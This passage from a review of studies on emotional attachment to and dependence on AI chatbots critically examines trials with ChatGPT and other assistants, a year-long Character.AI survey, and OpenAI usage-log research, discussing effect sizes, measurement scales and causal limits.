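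*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the pattern was absent among the people who played word games. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because hardly anyone thinks a word game is conscious. Scores for human qualities must therefore have been low and nearly uniform in that group, and a score that barely varies cannot correlate with much.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured attachment and dependence separately. For five weeks, 89 people used an assigned assistant (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal and social matters. Another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally did. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, prior use of AI and mental health conditions. Every week, participants rated how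 strongly they agreed that they felt attached to the AI.

Attachment rose by 61 percent in the first group and 28 percent in the second (p = 0.035 for the difference). Perceived AI empathy rose by 26 points more in the first group than in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in dependence. The estimated gap was −0.7 points, with a margin from about −12 to +10, and 15 percent of each group had at least one of five symptoms of dependence at the end.

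The 33 points sound larger than they are, because the researchers expressed each change as a percentage of the starting score. A move from 1 to 2 on the five-point scale counts as a 100 percent rise, while a move from 4 to 5 counts as 25 percent. The average rating was 2.58, on the side of disagreement. Also, those who chatted every day rated one named assistant, while the comparison group rated AI in general, and it's easier to feel attached to ChatGPT than to a whole technology.

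It is also unclear what participants meant by "attached". Of the 45 people in the first group whose rating rose, 21 disagreed at the end that they had developed an emotional attachment. They may have been attached to the assistant as people are to a useful tool. Others clearly meant more, such as one participant who reported crying while saying goodbye to ChatGPT and expected to miss it deeply.

If warm feelings toward a chatbot regularly came with dependence, the group whose attachment rose should also have become more dependent. The study was too small to rule out a modest rise, and its dependence scale covers problems such as excessive use and loss of control, which few people would develop in five weeks. Still, attachment and dependence did not rise together here, so researchers cannot assume that measuring one also measures the other.

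### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* covers a much longer period, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. The study measured how much chatting had become part of daily life, how much people used chatbots for company, and how much they confided in them. These questions are mostly about what people do with a chatbot, not what they feel toward it. The study measured well-being with a general questionnaire on thriving.

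People who were heavily involved at the start tended to be heavily involved a year later, and those who were heavily involved a year later reported slightly lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the start. This indirect link was between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations for each of the three measures. Involvement at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being.

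The researchers also tested whether chatting displaces time with other people. Users who were more involved at the second survey spent less time with others in person (coefficients from −0.14 to −0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients gives about −0.02, a change that would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 49th.

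The paper's title presents sustained companionship as a predictor of lower well-being, but the decisive measurements (current chatting, time with other people and well-being) were all taken on the same day, in the second survey. The figures would look the same if people had become unhappy first, for example after moving to a new city during the year and losing touch with friends, and then turned to Character.AI. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, and 108 of the 439 who did had stopped using the platform.

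None of the three randomised trials that measured social life found a clear effect on it, although every group in the ChatGPT trial used a chatbot. The two correlational analyses, one from that trial and one from Character.AI, found that users who liked the chatbot more or were more involved with it had slightly less contact with people. The simplest explanation is that people who have less company use chatbots more. But the randomised trials lasted three or four weeks, and most participants probably chatted for not much more than the required five or ten minutes a day. Chatting for an hour every evening for a year could reduce the time people spend with friends, and a month-long trial would not detect that.

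### Answers and logs

OpenAI can compare what ChatGPT users report with what they do, because it has a record of their conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, in a way designed to protect users' privacy. They also surveyed over 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT, and analysed the logs of their four-week trial with the MIT researchers.

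Average use in the trial was only slightly above the required minimum, but Phang and colleagues found that a small number of participants spent far longer. Participants with longer logged use also tended to report more emotional dependence and more problematic use, and software detected more signs of emotional content in their conversations. In the wider data from the platform, very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence.

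This is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, because usage logs are not affected by people's tendency to agree with statements and share no wording with the dependence scale. It supports the view that people with high dependence scores behave differently from others, but does not show that long conversations made them dependent. Phang and colleagues note that participants' emotional well-being at the start strongly influenced both how much they used the chatbot and how they felt at the end, so unhappy people may have talked more and stayed unhappy. The pattern also depends heavily on a few people, who account for most of the very long use.

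Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of dependence in individual cases, since someone may keep one open all day to fix a spreadsheet. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, compared dependence scales with whether participants considered themselves dependent on AI. Time-based measures did not match these self-reports well. Even participants who considered themselves dependent mostly did not agree strongly with the scale items.

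One item, which Fang and colleagues also used, was about always needing the chatbot to be available. Participants who considered themselves dependent had a median answer of 2.5 out of 5, against 1 for the others, so half of the dependent group disagreed with the item, answering 2 or lower. The researchers take this to mean that the scales do not match how people experience dependence. But the item's correlation of 0.50 with people's own view suggests a narrower problem, that it ranks people in roughly the right order but sets too high a threshold for dependence. This matters little for correlations, such as those in the ChatGPT trial. It does affect how to interpret the trial's low starting average of 1.45, because some participants might have called themselves dependent if asked directly.
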